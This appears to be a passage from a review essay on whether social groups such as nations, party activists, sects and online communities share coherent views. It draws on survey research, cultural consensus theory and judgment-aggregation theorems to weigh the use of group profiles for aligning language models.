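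Recent European evidence supports part of Welzel's case. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten language models' answers to dozens of questions about values and opinions with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each person's answers matched each model's. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variance in these scores, depending on the model. That was about as much as, or more than, 15 other characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation, age and religion.

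The differences between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had roughly the same mix of people. This suggests that countries don't differ just because some have more graduates or churchgoers. The largest gap between two countries was 0.09, between Sweden and Bulgaria. The largest gap for any other characteristic was 0.05, with Protestants at one end and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians at the other.

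These scores measure agreement with a model, so the percentages aren't shares of variation in values. Each score also combines many answers, which averages out some of the noise. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions from Schwartz's questionnaire, country explained much less for most of the models. They suggest that broader questions may pick up a country's political climate and media as well as its values. Country and personal characteristics together explained considerably more than either did alone, which conflicts with Welzel's claim that other groupings add almost nothing.

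### Differences that don't carry over to everyday requests

People ask chatbots to suggest a holiday, write a headline or help them talk to their mother, but rarely ask whether abortion is justifiable. Zhang and colleagues used a survey to test whether national differences in values appear in these everyday requests.

The survey's two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression, come from Inglehart and Welzel, who had found them in the World Values Survey. Before the main survey, its researchers ran a small study of about 200 people per country, who could write their own ideal responses. These two dimensions seemed to distinguish people's preferences better than the alternatives did, so the survey focused on them.

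In the main survey, 3,000 people in each of the five countries saw 20 requests from a set of 60. For each request they chose one of four responses: one at each end of a dimension, a balanced one and a standard one from the model Llama 3.3. The researchers scored a secular or self-expressive choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or security-minded one as 0, then averaged each person's scores, leaving out choices of the standard response.

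The distributions were very similar across countries. The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, which researchers have used to map the world's cultures, did not explain differences between the countries on these requests. Zhang and colleagues think the subject matter may be responsible. Inglehart and Welzel derived the dimensions from questions about topics such as God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride, few of which come up in requests for productivity tips.

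Some of the wide variation within each country must be chance. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven for each if they were evenly divided. Someone who chose at random among the three scored responses would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 over seven choices. If everyone in a country chose at random, their scores would therefore form a single cluster around "balanced", with about a quarter of people in each quadrant. People might also have chosen the clearest or funniest response without thinking about values, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A good check would be to test whether a person's choices on half of the requests predict their choices on the other half.

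Random choices are less likely to explain the similarity between countries. With 3,000 people in each country, such choices should nearly cancel out in the averages, so any large national difference on these requests should still have been visible. The survey covered only five countries and 60 requests, and participants did not write the requests. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a country's position on a map of world values will help a model write a wedding toast for someone in that country.

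### Does a group have a single set of answers?

Anthropologists can test agreement within a group using cultural consensus theory. Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced it in 1986 for situations in which the researcher doesn't know the right answers to the questions, such as which illnesses a village considers contagious. If the villagers share a set of answers, the researcher should be able to work them out from the pattern of agreement among the villagers.

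The theory assumes that two people agree only to the extent that each of them knows the shared answers. If $c_i$ is how closely person $i$ follows those answers, which the theory calls "competence", then the agreement between persons $i$ and $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = c_i c_j$$

The same rule that linked two issues through a single left-right line applies here, with people in place of issues. The researcher puts the agreement between every pair of people into a matrix and calculates its eigenvalues, which add up to the number of people. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern one underlying set of answers can account for. If the group has one set of answers, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second, and the usual rule of thumb is at least three times as large.

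In a group of four where everyone has a competence of 0.8, each pair's agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The table compares this group with three others.

| Group of four | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares one set of answers | 2.92 | 0.36 | 8.1 |
| Two pairs with unrelated sets of answers | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1 |
| Nobody agrees with anybody | 1 | 1 | 1 |
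| Two pairs with opposite sets of answers | 2.92 | 0.36 | 8.1 |

A group can fail the test because it contains several subcultures or because it has no shared answers. The later eigenvalues help to distinguish these cases. With two subcultures, the first two eigenvalues are both well above the rest (0.36 in the example), while in a group without any agreement, all the eigenvalues are about equal.

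The group in the last row passes the test but shouldn't, because it is evenly split. Its ratio is high because a single set of answers fits both pairs perfectly if it is reversed for one of them. Researchers therefore also check for negative competence scores, which would reveal the people who give the reverse answers.

The word "competence" also fits values poorly. A villager who gives an unusual answer about an illness may not know what the others believe, whereas a citizen who does so about abortion probably knows and disagrees.

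In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to World Values Survey answers from ten countries on 12 subjects. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany) and five with a lot (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). They then asked ten language models to answer as someone from each country would, using six prompts for each model, which gave them 60 simulated respondents per country.

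In a joint analysis of people and models, people followed the shared answers more closely than the models did on several subjects, including well-being, political participation, migration, trust and social norms. In separate analyses, people also agreed with one another more closely than the models did on ethical values. The first eigenvalue accounted for 22 percentage points more of the pattern among people than among models in the less diverse countries, and 10 points more in the diverse ones.

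The largest difference, about 31 points, was on well-being in the less diverse countries. But the well-being questions asked how often people's families had gone without things like food, medicine or a safe home in the past year. Most people in a rich country can presumably answer "never" to nearly all of these. Their agreement reflects similar circumstances and is little evidence of whether people in Japan or the Netherlands share values.

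The models agreed with each other more strongly than people did on religion, corruption, and science and technology. Their shared answers matched the people's on 80% to 100% of questions about religion and corruption, but on science and technology they matched on only 36% of questions in the diverse countries and 48% in the others.

Pothugunta and Lalor report the strength of human consensus only relative to the models', so their results don't show whether the people in each country passed the test. Their method could also make consensus look stronger than it is. It ignores the sign of the competence scores, so people who reversed the shared answers would still count as competent. It also measures agreement by correlation, which ignores how high or low a person's answers are overall. Suppose one person thinks that few politicians and no journalists are corrupt, and another thinks that all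 politicians and most journalists are. If their other answers follow the same pattern, the two sets of answers correlate perfectly.

A high figure is also weaker evidence of agreement when the questionnaire is short. With five questions, as on corruption and well-being, the first eigenvalue must account for at least a quarter of the total even if everybody answers at random. This affects people and models alike, so it doesn't invalidate comparisons between them.

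Pothugunta and Lalor classify countries as "single-culture" or "multi-culture" by the chance that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups, which is 1% in Japan and 66% in Peru. But if ethnic groups account for only 1% or 2% of the variance in cultural norms, this measure is a poor guide to how much people's values differ, and Japan could easily contain as much disagreement as Peru.

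### Do the questions mean the same thing everywhere?

All these comparisons assume that the same answer reflects the same value in different countries. Researchers call this measurement invariance. In the standard model, a person's answer $y$ to a question depends on the underlying value $\eta$ in a way that may differ between groups:

$$y = \tau_g + \lambda_g \eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\lambda_g$ is how strongly the answer reflects the value in group $g$, $\tau_g$ is the average answer of someone at the zero point of the value, and $\varepsilon$ is error. Invariance has three levels, each stricter than the one before. Configural invariance requires the same questions to reflect the same value in every country. Metric invariance also requires $\lambda_g$ to be the same in every country, so that a given difference in the value produces the same difference in answers. Scalar invariance requires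 $\tau_g$ to be the same as well. Without it, two countries with identical values can have different average answers.

In the obedience example, one country averaged 6 and the other 5. If the word for "obedience" sounded more pleasant in the first country's language, that alone could raise every answer there by a point. The between-group share would still be 6%, but none of it would reflect a difference in values. A shift in the opposite direction could hide a real difference. Modest differences in wording matter when the shares are as small as 2% to 12%.

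In their review of the dispute, Wightman and colleagues note Alemán and Woods's 2016 warning that value scales from the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. In 2018, Sokolov made a related criticism of Welzel's index of emancipative values, which combines answers on subjects such as gender equality and personal choice. Schwartz's shorter questionnaire in the European Social Survey has done better, with several researchers finding metric invariance. But metric invariance only justifies comparing how values relate to other things, while comparing national averages requires scalar invariance.

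Welzel and his co-authors reply that the critics are using the wrong test. They argue that an index can combine attitudes that belong together in theory, even if answers to the questions don't correlate in the same way everywhere. They would instead test whether national averages are related to things like democracy and economic development as the theory predicts, and they are. This is reasonable evidence that the averages contain real information, though a bias that varied with wealth or education could produce some of the same correlations.

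The reply does little to support using a profile to steer a model. If people's answers to the questions behind a score don't correlate within a country, the score gives the model little basis for answering new questions, however strongly national averages correlate with democracy.

People in different countries can also understand a value in the same way but connect it with different behaviour. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and Britain, most of them students, to describe situations in which particular values mattered. For several values, the typical behaviour differed between countries, although it varied a lot within each country too. In a second study of 677 people, participants could match a behaviour to the right value even when only people from another country had mentioned that behaviour. So they seemed to share the abstract idea and differ in which examples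 came to mind.

Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier research on Turkey, where people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. In most other European countries, people who valued general equality more also tended to support gender equality more, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative. A model given only Turkey's score on equality would probably get its people's views on gender roles wrong.

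## Which kinds of group come closest to a shared set of views?

Nations are loose groups, as are most ethnic groups and denominations. A party or a sect might be more coherent. Converse gave a reason to expect such differences. He thought people with barely connected opinions on policy could still have closely connected opinions about other groups of people.

Converse's evidence came from two questions he put to the public, one on whether the federal government should act to desegregate schools and the other on whether it should ensure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing. The coefficient between the two sets of answers was 0.57, while no other pair in his table for the public exceeded 0.45. If you knew which of two people was more favourable on one question, you could correctly guess who was more favourable on the other nearly 80 times in 100. Among the candidates for Congress,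 who were more consistent on almost everything else, the coefficient for this pair was only 0.31.

The comparison is a little shaky because the candidates were asked a different question about schools, which was whether federal aid to education should go to segregated ones. Some said no because they opposed federal aid to any school. Converse left out the 7% who gave signs of this, but others may have had the same reason without mentioning it. His explanation is still plausible. He thought politicians saw the questions as being about states' rights and federal power as well as race, while most voters based both answers on whether they sympathised with Black people.

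The 0.57 comes from the whole public, and people who consistently opposed both policies raised it as much as people who consistently supported them. It therefore shows that a person's opinions on different questions about a visible group tend to be consistent, not that the members of any group agree with each other. That consistency might let a developer extend a profile from one question about the visible group to another.

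### What members need to know

Converse argued that belonging to a group can shape a person's political views only if the person knows that the group exists and how a party or policy is relevant to it. He called the second kind of knowledge "linking" information.

People may not even know that their group exists. People can see racial differences, and a church has a building, meetings and officers, but a social class or a nation is harder to notice. In the Pripet marshes of eastern Europe in the mid-1930s, nearly half of the people whom researchers classed as White Ruthenian had no idea that such a nationality existed.

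Linking information spreads easily when it is simple. In 1960, almost every American learned that John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, was Catholic, and this affected the votes of even the least informed Protestants and Catholics. Social class also became unusually relevant to voting after the Second World War, but understanding why took more background knowledge, and the least informed voters hardly responded.

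Class and religion predicted votes best among the most politically involved third of the public. Among the least involved, class had essentially no relationship to party choice. A political profile of "working-class voters" may therefore describe the politically involved members fairly well but the rest hardly at all.

### Parties and their activists

Party supporters have less need to connect issues for themselves, because politicians tell them where the party stands. But Baldassarri and Gelman found that most supporters disagree with their party on at least one issue. Activists disagree with their party much less. In *Activists and Conflict Extension in American Party Politics*, Layman, Carsey and colleagues (2010) used surveys of national convention delegates and other campaign activists from 1972 to 2004. They averaged each person's answers separately for social welfare, race and cultural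 issues, then counted how many people fell on the same side of the midpoint on all three.

In 1972, nearly 63% of Democratic activists were liberal on all three, while nearly 72% of Republican activists were mixed or moderate. The Republicans then became much more consistent.

| Activists on their party's usual side | 1972 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats on social welfare | 77% | 98% |
| Democrats on race | 74% | 79% |
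| Democrats on cultural issues | 82% | 91% |
| Republicans on social welfare | 31% | 77% |
| Republicans on race | 77% | 80% |
| Republicans on cultural issues | 42% | 70% |

The 2004 figures imply that at least 68% of Democratic activists were liberal on all three subjects. That minimum assumes that no one was an exception on more than one subject. The share of Republican activists who were conservative on all three was between 27% and 70%. The test is lenient, since someone barely to the right of the midpoint counts as conservative, and the data are limited because only about one delegate in five answered the 2004 online survey. But no other group in this comparison has shown agreement across such different subjects.

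Some of this agreement developed after people had joined. Layman and colleagues followed 911 activists from 1992 to 2000 and found that many moved toward their party's positions, especially those most committed to the party. However, Hershey and Birkhead (2018), in *Assessing the Ideological Extremism of American Party Activists*, found that although activists tend to be more extreme than other supporters, donors, campaigners and people who try to persuade others differ from one another in their political views.

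Activists are also easier to find. Converse estimated that the most politically sophisticated 6% of the electorate made up more than 15% of the audience at a typical rally, while the least sophisticated 21% made up about 1%. Text from a party's most visible members will therefore overrepresent its politically sophisticated members.

For *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on tweets by committed partisans from each side, then compared the models' responses with answers to a national survey. The models matched the survey answers much better than several simpler methods did. But the questions were about public figures and social groups, where Converse would have expected the most coherence, so the result gives less reason to trust such a model on housing policy or foreign aid.

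### Churches and sects

A strict sect can regulate far more of life than a party does. The Shakers required celibacy and shared property, and they opposed taking part in politics. Celibacy made the community depend on recruits, who could know what they were agreeing to. A profile of the Shakers could have covered many subjects accurately. However, Converse described the sect's beliefs and way of life as a visitor would find them, without a survey of what individual Shakers thought.

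In most religious groups, even one person's beliefs and behaviour are only loosely connected. Chaves (2010), in *Rain Dances in the Dry Season*, concludes from decades of research that people's religious beliefs, attitudes and actions are rarely consistent, although writers on religion often assume they are. Belonging to a church that forbids something therefore doesn't reliably show that a person disapproves of it, let alone avoids it.

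This evidence is about consistency within a person, but members of a congregation could all share the same inconsistent views. Converse predicted that clergy would have more closely connected religious opinions than their congregations, as politicians do on politics, but he didn't test this. Most of the evidence on agreement is about broad categories such as "Protestant", which include people who never go to church. A proper test would ask every member of several congregations the same questions, including some about subjects their doctrine doesn't mention.

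### Black Americans and ideological labels

Black Americans vote together more than most groups do, even though belonging to the group doesn't depend on agreeing with a doctrine. About 85% of Black voters supported Kamala Harris in 2024, according to The Argument's *Black conservatives used to vote for Democrats. Will they always?* But in The Argument's polls from August 2025 to March 2026, only 38% called themselves liberal on social issues and 35% on economic ones. Among Black conservatives, 61% planned to vote for a Democrat for Congress, compared with 6% of white conservatives.

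Black Americans agree more about how to vote than about policy. Black voters were 33 percentage points less likely than Harris voters to say that same-sex marriages should have the same legal protections as traditional ones. Black Americans are more liberal than other Americans on racial issues, but they don't all agree on those either. After the Supreme Court ruled against race-based college admissions, 68% of Americans in a Gallup poll thought the decision was mostly a good thing, while Black respondents split evenly. A profile could accurately record that Black Americans favour affirmative action more than others do, but if it gave the group a single view of the ruling, it would misdescribe half of them. *The Politics of Respectability and Black Americans' Punitive Attitudes* (Jefferson, 2023) reports that some Black Americans also support punitive policies aimed at members of their own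 group.

Ideological labels may mislead researchers. Jefferson (2024) argues in *The Curious Case of Black "Conservatives"* that many Black Americans who call themselves conservative are unfamiliar with the term as political scientists use it. Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law summarises the findings in *'Black Conservatism' and Familiarity with Ideological Concepts*. From 1972 to 2016, the correlation between party and ideological label averaged 0.44 for white Americans and 0.12 for Black Americans. In 2016, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.001 respectively.

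Part of that gap is arithmetic. If 90% of a group support one party and half call themselves conservative, the correlation between party and ideology can't exceed 0.33, even if every supporter of the other party is conservative. So a low correlation inside a group can result from its members' agreement about party. But this limit can't explain a correlation of almost exactly zero.

Jefferson has more direct evidence of confusion over the words "liberal" and "conservative". In 2012, 30% of Black respondents rated Barack Obama as conservative and 29% rated his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney, as liberal. When asked about their own ideology, 41% of Black respondents said they didn't know, compared with 19% of white respondents. Jefferson also scored people on whether they could identify the parties and their presidential nominees as liberal or conservative. Black respondents with higher scores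 were less likely to call themselves conservative, and those who still did were more likely to be Republicans. The pattern held after he controlled for religiosity and other measures of social conservatism. A developer who sees "conservative" in a group's profile may therefore learn little about the policies its members want, because members may have chosen the word without being familiar with it.

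Others think that many of these people really are conservative, and that loyalty to the group keeps them voting for Democrats. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Tasha Philpot says that African Americans are conservative in several respects, particularly religion, but that group consciousness limits how much this affects their choice of party. Social pressure also plays a part. CDDRL mentions experiments in which Black participants were less likely to donate to Republican campaigns if they believed their community would find out. Jefferson accepts that such pressure exists but thinks it explains only some of the mismatch.

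The pressure may be weakening. The Argument reports that Harris won 75% of Black men under 30, compared with 94% for Obama in 2012. But *Bootstrap Blackness* (2026), which uses a 2020 survey and podcasts from 2014 to 2025, finds that Black men's support for Democrats is still strong, with only a modest rise in conservatism relative to Black women.

### Nations

Since countries differ in their average values, a developer might hope to infer a citizen's economic views from a nation's cultural ones, which would require the two to go together predictably. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) tested this with World Values Survey answers from 325,802 people in 99 nations, collected between 1989 and 2014. They compared views on three cultural topics (sexual morality, immigration and women's role in the workforce) with views on two economic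 ones (social welfare and private ownership of business).

All six average correlations between right-wing cultural and right-wing economic views were slightly negative, from −0.01 to −0.06. Depending on the pair, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in 7% to 21% of nations. In 34% to 58%, it was significantly negative, meaning that people with right-wing cultural views were more likely to have left-wing economic ones.

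The reversal was clearest in formerly communist countries, where opposition to immigration and support for private business had an average correlation of −0.12. If answers follow bell curves, someone who assumed that the two went together would be wrong about 54 times in 100, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Measurement error probably weakened these correlations, but random error would not have reversed their direction.

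Malka and colleagues use "protection–freedom" for the common pattern, in which people who value security and certainty tend to want both traditional norms and a government that protects them economically. People with less education or income lean the same way. The familiar left-right pairing of cultural and economic views appeared mainly among politically engaged people in developed, less traditional countries, and even there the connection was slight. So a citizen's cultural score barely predicts their economic views, and the likely direction of the link varies by country.

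### Online communities

Subreddits might produce close agreement because people can join or leave in seconds, the rules are often written down, and moderators can remove a post or ban its author. However, researchers have mostly measured how members like to talk. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) used a language model to extract values from highly upvoted comments in 80 subreddits. In 2016, only humour, relatability and concision were present in at least three quarters of the subreddits, and by 2022 concision had fallen below that threshold. Members' own accounts are similar. *The Language of Approval* (2025) cites a survey of 212 Reddit users in which about half of the values mentioned concerned the quality of content.

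*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) scores subreddits on Schwartz's ten values. As one would expect, subreddits for Quakers, Mormons and Orthodox Christians are among the most favourable to tradition. Subreddits about wet shaving and the operating systems FreeBSD and NixOS are among the most favourable to benevolence, presumably because members spend much of their time there helping each other with problems. The scores describe what people write in a subreddit, and may reveal little about their values elsewhere.

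A survey in *How Conversational Structure and Style Shape Online Community Experiences* (2025) includes the statement "Members of this community share the same values." This measures whether members believe they agree, and they might believe so because dissenters have left or stay quiet. To test whether members actually agree, researchers would have to ask them privately for their own positions and compare the answers with those of people outside the forum. Neither this survey nor Lin and Wei's benchmark does this.

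### Does choosing a group make it more coherent?

One explanation for these differences is that groups become coherent when people can join and leave, the group states a doctrine, and members face consequences for dissenting. The table gives a rough classification.

| Group | Can people join and leave? | Is there a doctrine? | Does dissent have a cost? | What members share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
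| Party activists | Yes | Yes | Often | Positions across several subjects |
| Party supporters | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Loyalty to the party, and some positions |
| Strict sects | Yes, sometimes at great cost | Yes | Yes | Probably a lot, but survey evidence is lacking |
| Broad religious labels | Usually | Yes | Rarely | A little more with each other than with outsiders |
| Black Americans | No | No | For voting Republican | Party choice, much more than policy |
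| Nations | With difficulty | Rarely | It varies | Values that most other nations share too |
| Subreddits | Yes | Often written rules | Downvotes and bans | Ways of talking; positions are mostly unmeasured |

Free movement can make groups more distinct even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two groups of 100 people split 60–40 and 40–60 on a yes-or-no question, which makes the between-group share 4%. If 10 dissenters from each group switch groups, the splits become 70–30 and 30–70, and the share rises to 16%. *The Cultural Divide* (Desmet and Wacziarg, 2018) includes this in a model of cultural change where people like to agree with those around them, and someone in the minority would rather change groups than change views if moving is free.

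In an earlier version of their 2021 paper, Desmet and Wacziarg compared the model with answers to 76 General Social Survey questions from 1972 to 2016, dividing Americans in 11 ways. The divides between parties and between religions grew most after the late 1990s, as the model would suggest for groups that people can choose. Racial divides grew only mildly, and those between men and women and between city and countryside did not grow. They found much the same in the published version (Desmet and Wacziarg, 2021), which used data up to 2018.

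The explanation fits the size of the divides less well. Over the whole period, answers differed more by age than by race or gender, although nobody chooses their age. All the divides were also small. On average, each accounted for only about 1% to 3% of the variation in answers, and in 2016 all 11 together predicted about 15%. Averaging over 76 questions hides some larger gaps, but it also shows that even groups people choose have distinctive views on few subjects. Desmet and Wacziarg present the model as a way to interpret these trends and do not claim to have tested it.

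Black Americans' voting suggests that social pressure can produce agreement even when people can't freely join or leave a group and it has no doctrine, but mainly on the behaviour they are pressured about. Party activists choose to join, share a doctrine and face social pressure, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to their agreement. Activists also follow politics more closely than other supporters, and knowledgeable people tend to have more consistent opinions whether or not they join a group. Researchers could separate these influences better by following people from before they join a group until after they leave it.

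## Can a group have a steady and consistent profile when its members do not?

A group's average can stay almost the same from one survey to the next even if its members disagree and keep changing their answers. This is the strongest argument for group profiles, since a profile is meant to describe the group, not any one member.

### Why averages are steadier than people

Averaging many people cancels most random error, just as averaging many questions does. How reliable the averages are depends on the between-group share, $s$, and on the number of people surveyed in each group, $n$:

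$$\text{reliability of group averages} = \frac{ns}{1 + (n-1)s}$$

The fraction used earlier to calculate how accurately several answers measure one person's ideology also applies here, with people in place of answers. With a between-group share of 5% and 500 people per group, the reliability is 25 / 25.95, or 0.96. If researchers surveyed a new 500 people from each group, the new averages would correlate with the old ones at about 0.96, even though a person's group predicts only 5% of the variance in individual answers. The reliability falls to 0.72 with 50 people per group and 0.34 with ten, so small communities benefit much less from averaging.

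At that share, two groups might split 61–39 and 39–61 on a yes-or-no question, as in the earlier table. A survey of 500 people in each group would usually estimate these percentages to within about four points, so the researcher could be confident that the groups differ.

Changes in people's answers can cancel out too. In Converse's panel, the national totals hardly moved between interviews, although many people switched sides. According to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), this was one reason Converse doubted that people had really changed their minds, since the conversions in each direction would have had to balance almost perfectly.

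Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, looked for the same steadiness in 1,128 policy questions that American surveys asked at least twice between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, national opinion never changed by as much as six percentage points, roughly the change needed to rule out sampling error. Of the 556 larger changes, 44% were under ten points. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to check, only 31 showed opinion swinging back and forth within two to four years.

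Coin-tossing can't be the whole explanation, because it would split every question evenly, and some of these questions had lopsided majorities. When opinion did move, Page and Shapiro could usually find a sensible cause. During recessions, for example, fewer Americans wanted to spend money on the space programme.

These are good reasons to think that a large group's average answers are steady. They are less reassuring when the alignment target is the group's most common answer, because a drop in support from 52% to 47% would count as no change in these figures but would reverse the answer recorded for the group.

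Page and Shapiro also made the bolder claim that the majority's positions usually fit together well enough for one intelligent, reasonably well-informed person to hold them all. They admitted in 1988 that this coherence is hard to show with numbers. According to the publisher's summary of their later book, *The Rational Public*, collective opinion reflects a stable system of values that most Americans share. But steadiness doesn't establish coherence, because a group could give the same contradictory answers every year.

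### Errors that don't cancel

Errors cancel only if they are as likely to go one way as the other. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus (2003) argues against Page and Shapiro that the mistakes of poorly informed people often don't cancel.

Suppose a survey asks 100 people about a complicated "Fair Rents Plan". Thirty have studied it, and 24 of them oppose it. The other 70 guess. If they guess by tossing coins, 35 say yes, and total support is 41%. The majority still agrees with most of the informed people, but opposition is 59% overall, compared with 80% among the informed. Now suppose the plan's attractive name leads 49 of the 70 to say yes. Total support rises to 55%, and the majority now disagrees with most of the informed people. This result would be just as steady as the first, and surveying more people would only measure the same mistake more precisely.

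Even random guessing can distort a profile if some kinds of people guess more than others. Althaus's *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* (1996) reports that poorly informed people choose "no opinion" more often and answer more randomly when they do answer. A small, well-informed minority can therefore have a large effect on the totals. Informed people tend to be richer, so polls can overstate how conservative a population is on economics.

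For example, 20 rich members of a group might all oppose a new tax. The 80 poorer members would all support it if they understood it, but only 20 of them understand it, and the other 60 answer the survey by tossing a coin. The results would show the group evenly split, although 80% would support the tax if everyone understood it.

No one can observe what a fully informed public would say, but researchers can estimate it by assuming that poorly informed people, if they learned more, would answer like well-informed people of the same age, income and so on. Such estimates from American surveys in 1988 and 1992 suggest that lack of information made the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others. The assumption may be wrong, and a developer may prefer people's actual views to the ones they might have after studying an issue. But a developer who uses the actual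 views shouldn't assume that averaging has removed the mistakes in them.

Druckman and Leeper (2011), in *Is Public Opinion Stable?*, offer a different reason for caution. They think pollsters tend to ask about prominent issues when those issues are in the news and people's opinions on them are firmest. The public might look less steady on less familiar subjects or in quieter periods.

A steady average can also depend on people hearing both sides of an argument. Druckman and Leeper illustrate this with a 2009 experiment by Chong and Druckman on the Patriot Act, an American law that expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001. About 1,300 people rated their support for the law on a seven-point scale twice, about ten days apart. Before each rating, participants read that the law helped prevent terrorism, that it threatened civil liberties, both, or neither.

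The researchers led some participants to form only weak opinions. Those who read a new argument before the second rating moved toward it, and those who read nothing new drifted back toward the opinions of people who had read no arguments. Yet the average rating barely changed, from 4.40 to 4.38, because similar numbers of people had read each side. Participants led to form strong opinions mostly kept the view that the first argument had given them, so they would have held the opposite view just as steadily if they had happened to read the other argument first.

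The two arguments appeared about equally often in the *New York Times* from 2001 to 2005, which may help explain why national opinion on the law changed so little. An online community might not have this balance. If its members hear mostly one side, and that side changes its message, their average opinion could shift quickly.

### A majority on every question

One person could perhaps hold every majority position, as Page and Shapiro say, but few people may do so. Suppose 60% of a group takes the majority side on each of ten unrelated issues. The share that takes the majority side on all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. In a community of 1,000 people, the profile of majority positions would fit about six. If the same people were in the majority every time, it would fit 600.

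Real opinions fall between these extremes. The table assumes that people's underlying positions follow bell curves and that every pair of issues is equally correlated.

| Correlation between positions on any two issues | Share holding the majority view on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 60% |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, far higher than the typical American figures, 85% of the group would disagree with the profile on at least one issue. Larger majorities help, but with 90% majorities on ten unrelated issues, only about 35% of the group would hold all ten majority views.

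The average member agrees with six of the ten entries in every row of the table, so a researcher who knows only how many people give each answer to each question (the marginal distributions) can't tell the rows apart. Telling them apart requires the joint distribution, which records how many people give each combination of answers.

### Majorities that contradict each other

When issues are logically connected, a profile of majority positions may be one that no consistent person could hold. The budget example at the start showed that this can happen, and three voters are enough to produce it.

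| | More spending? | Lower taxes? | Balanced budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Starting from a balanced budget, each voter has a workable plan. Ana would borrow to pay for more spending and lower taxes, Ben would raise taxes to pay for more spending, and Cara would cut spending to lower taxes. But the group votes two to one for each of more spending, lower taxes and no borrowing, which can't all be done together.

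Averaging amounts of money avoids this contradiction. Suppose Ana wants to spend 30 billion more, tax 30 billion less and borrow 60 billion. Ben wants to raise spending and taxes by 30 billion each, and Cara wants to cut both by 30 billion. On average, they want 10 billion more spending, 10 billion less tax and 20 billion of borrowing. The average budget adds up because each voter's budget does. But nobody proposed it, and it includes borrowing, although the majority, Ben and Cara, want a balanced budget.

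List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, prove that the trouble with yes-or-no questions goes well beyond simple majorities. They consider any procedure that turns members' judgments into a judgment for the group, and set three conditions:

- It must work for every possible combination of members' opinions, as long as each member is consistent (universal domain).
- It must treat members alike, so that swapping two people's opinions makes no difference (anonymity).
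- The group's answer to each question must depend only on members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question (systematicity).

They also want the group's judgments to be as rational as its members'. The group must answer every question, never accept both a claim and its opposite, and accept whatever follows from the claims it has accepted. List and Pettit show that no procedure can guarantee all of this for two or more people when the questions include two separate claims and whether both are true.

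Apart from ties, a modal target made from yes-or-no questions satisfies the three conditions, so it can't guarantee a rational profile. Requiring a bigger majority doesn't fix this. If the three voters had to be unanimous, the group would avoid contradicting itself but would have no position on spending, taxes or borrowing.

The theorem shows that contradictions can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common. Many entries in a profile, such as views on abortion and foreign aid, have no logical connection, so they can't contradict each other. Large majorities can also rule out contradictions within a small set of questions. If more than two-thirds of a group supports each of three positions, at least one member must hold all three, so the positions can conflict only if that member is inconsistent.

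Majority voting can also avoid contradictions when the members' disagreements follow a certain pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) requires that the members can be lined up in one order so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. If the number of members is odd, the group's answers then match those of the person in the middle, because any majority must include that person. The group's answers are consistent because the middle person's are.

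For example, five people who all want a balanced budget might line up by how large a government they want. The two on the left want more spending, the two on the right want lower taxes, and the person in the middle wants neither. Like the middle person, the majority accepts a balanced budget but rejects both more spending and lower taxes. Ana, Ben and Cara can't line up this way. Each is the only one to reject something, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two.

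List's condition is much stricter than the constraint that surveys measure, because a correlation allows many exceptions. Even without it, majority positions are consistent whenever more than half of the members hold all of them. In the ten-issue example, this happens when opinions are perfectly aligned, but not when they correlate at 0.5.

Groups can also avoid contradictions by giving up one of the other conditions. A company may let its directors settle conflicts, which gives up anonymity. The result may be consistent, but it is partly the directors' view. The same could be true of the official positions of a church or party.

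Another option is to vote only on basic questions and deduce the rest, which gives up systematicity. A developer does something similar when using a group's values to work out its opinions on new issues. List and Pettit illustrate the risk with three workers who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable.

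| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A model given only the majority's answers to the first three questions would infer that the group wants to give up the pay rise. The inference would be valid, but every worker would disagree with the conclusion.

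The same problem can build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. The party can change one of its commitments. But a developer who combines conflicting surveys from different years has to decide which result to discard, and the surveys may not show which one it should be.

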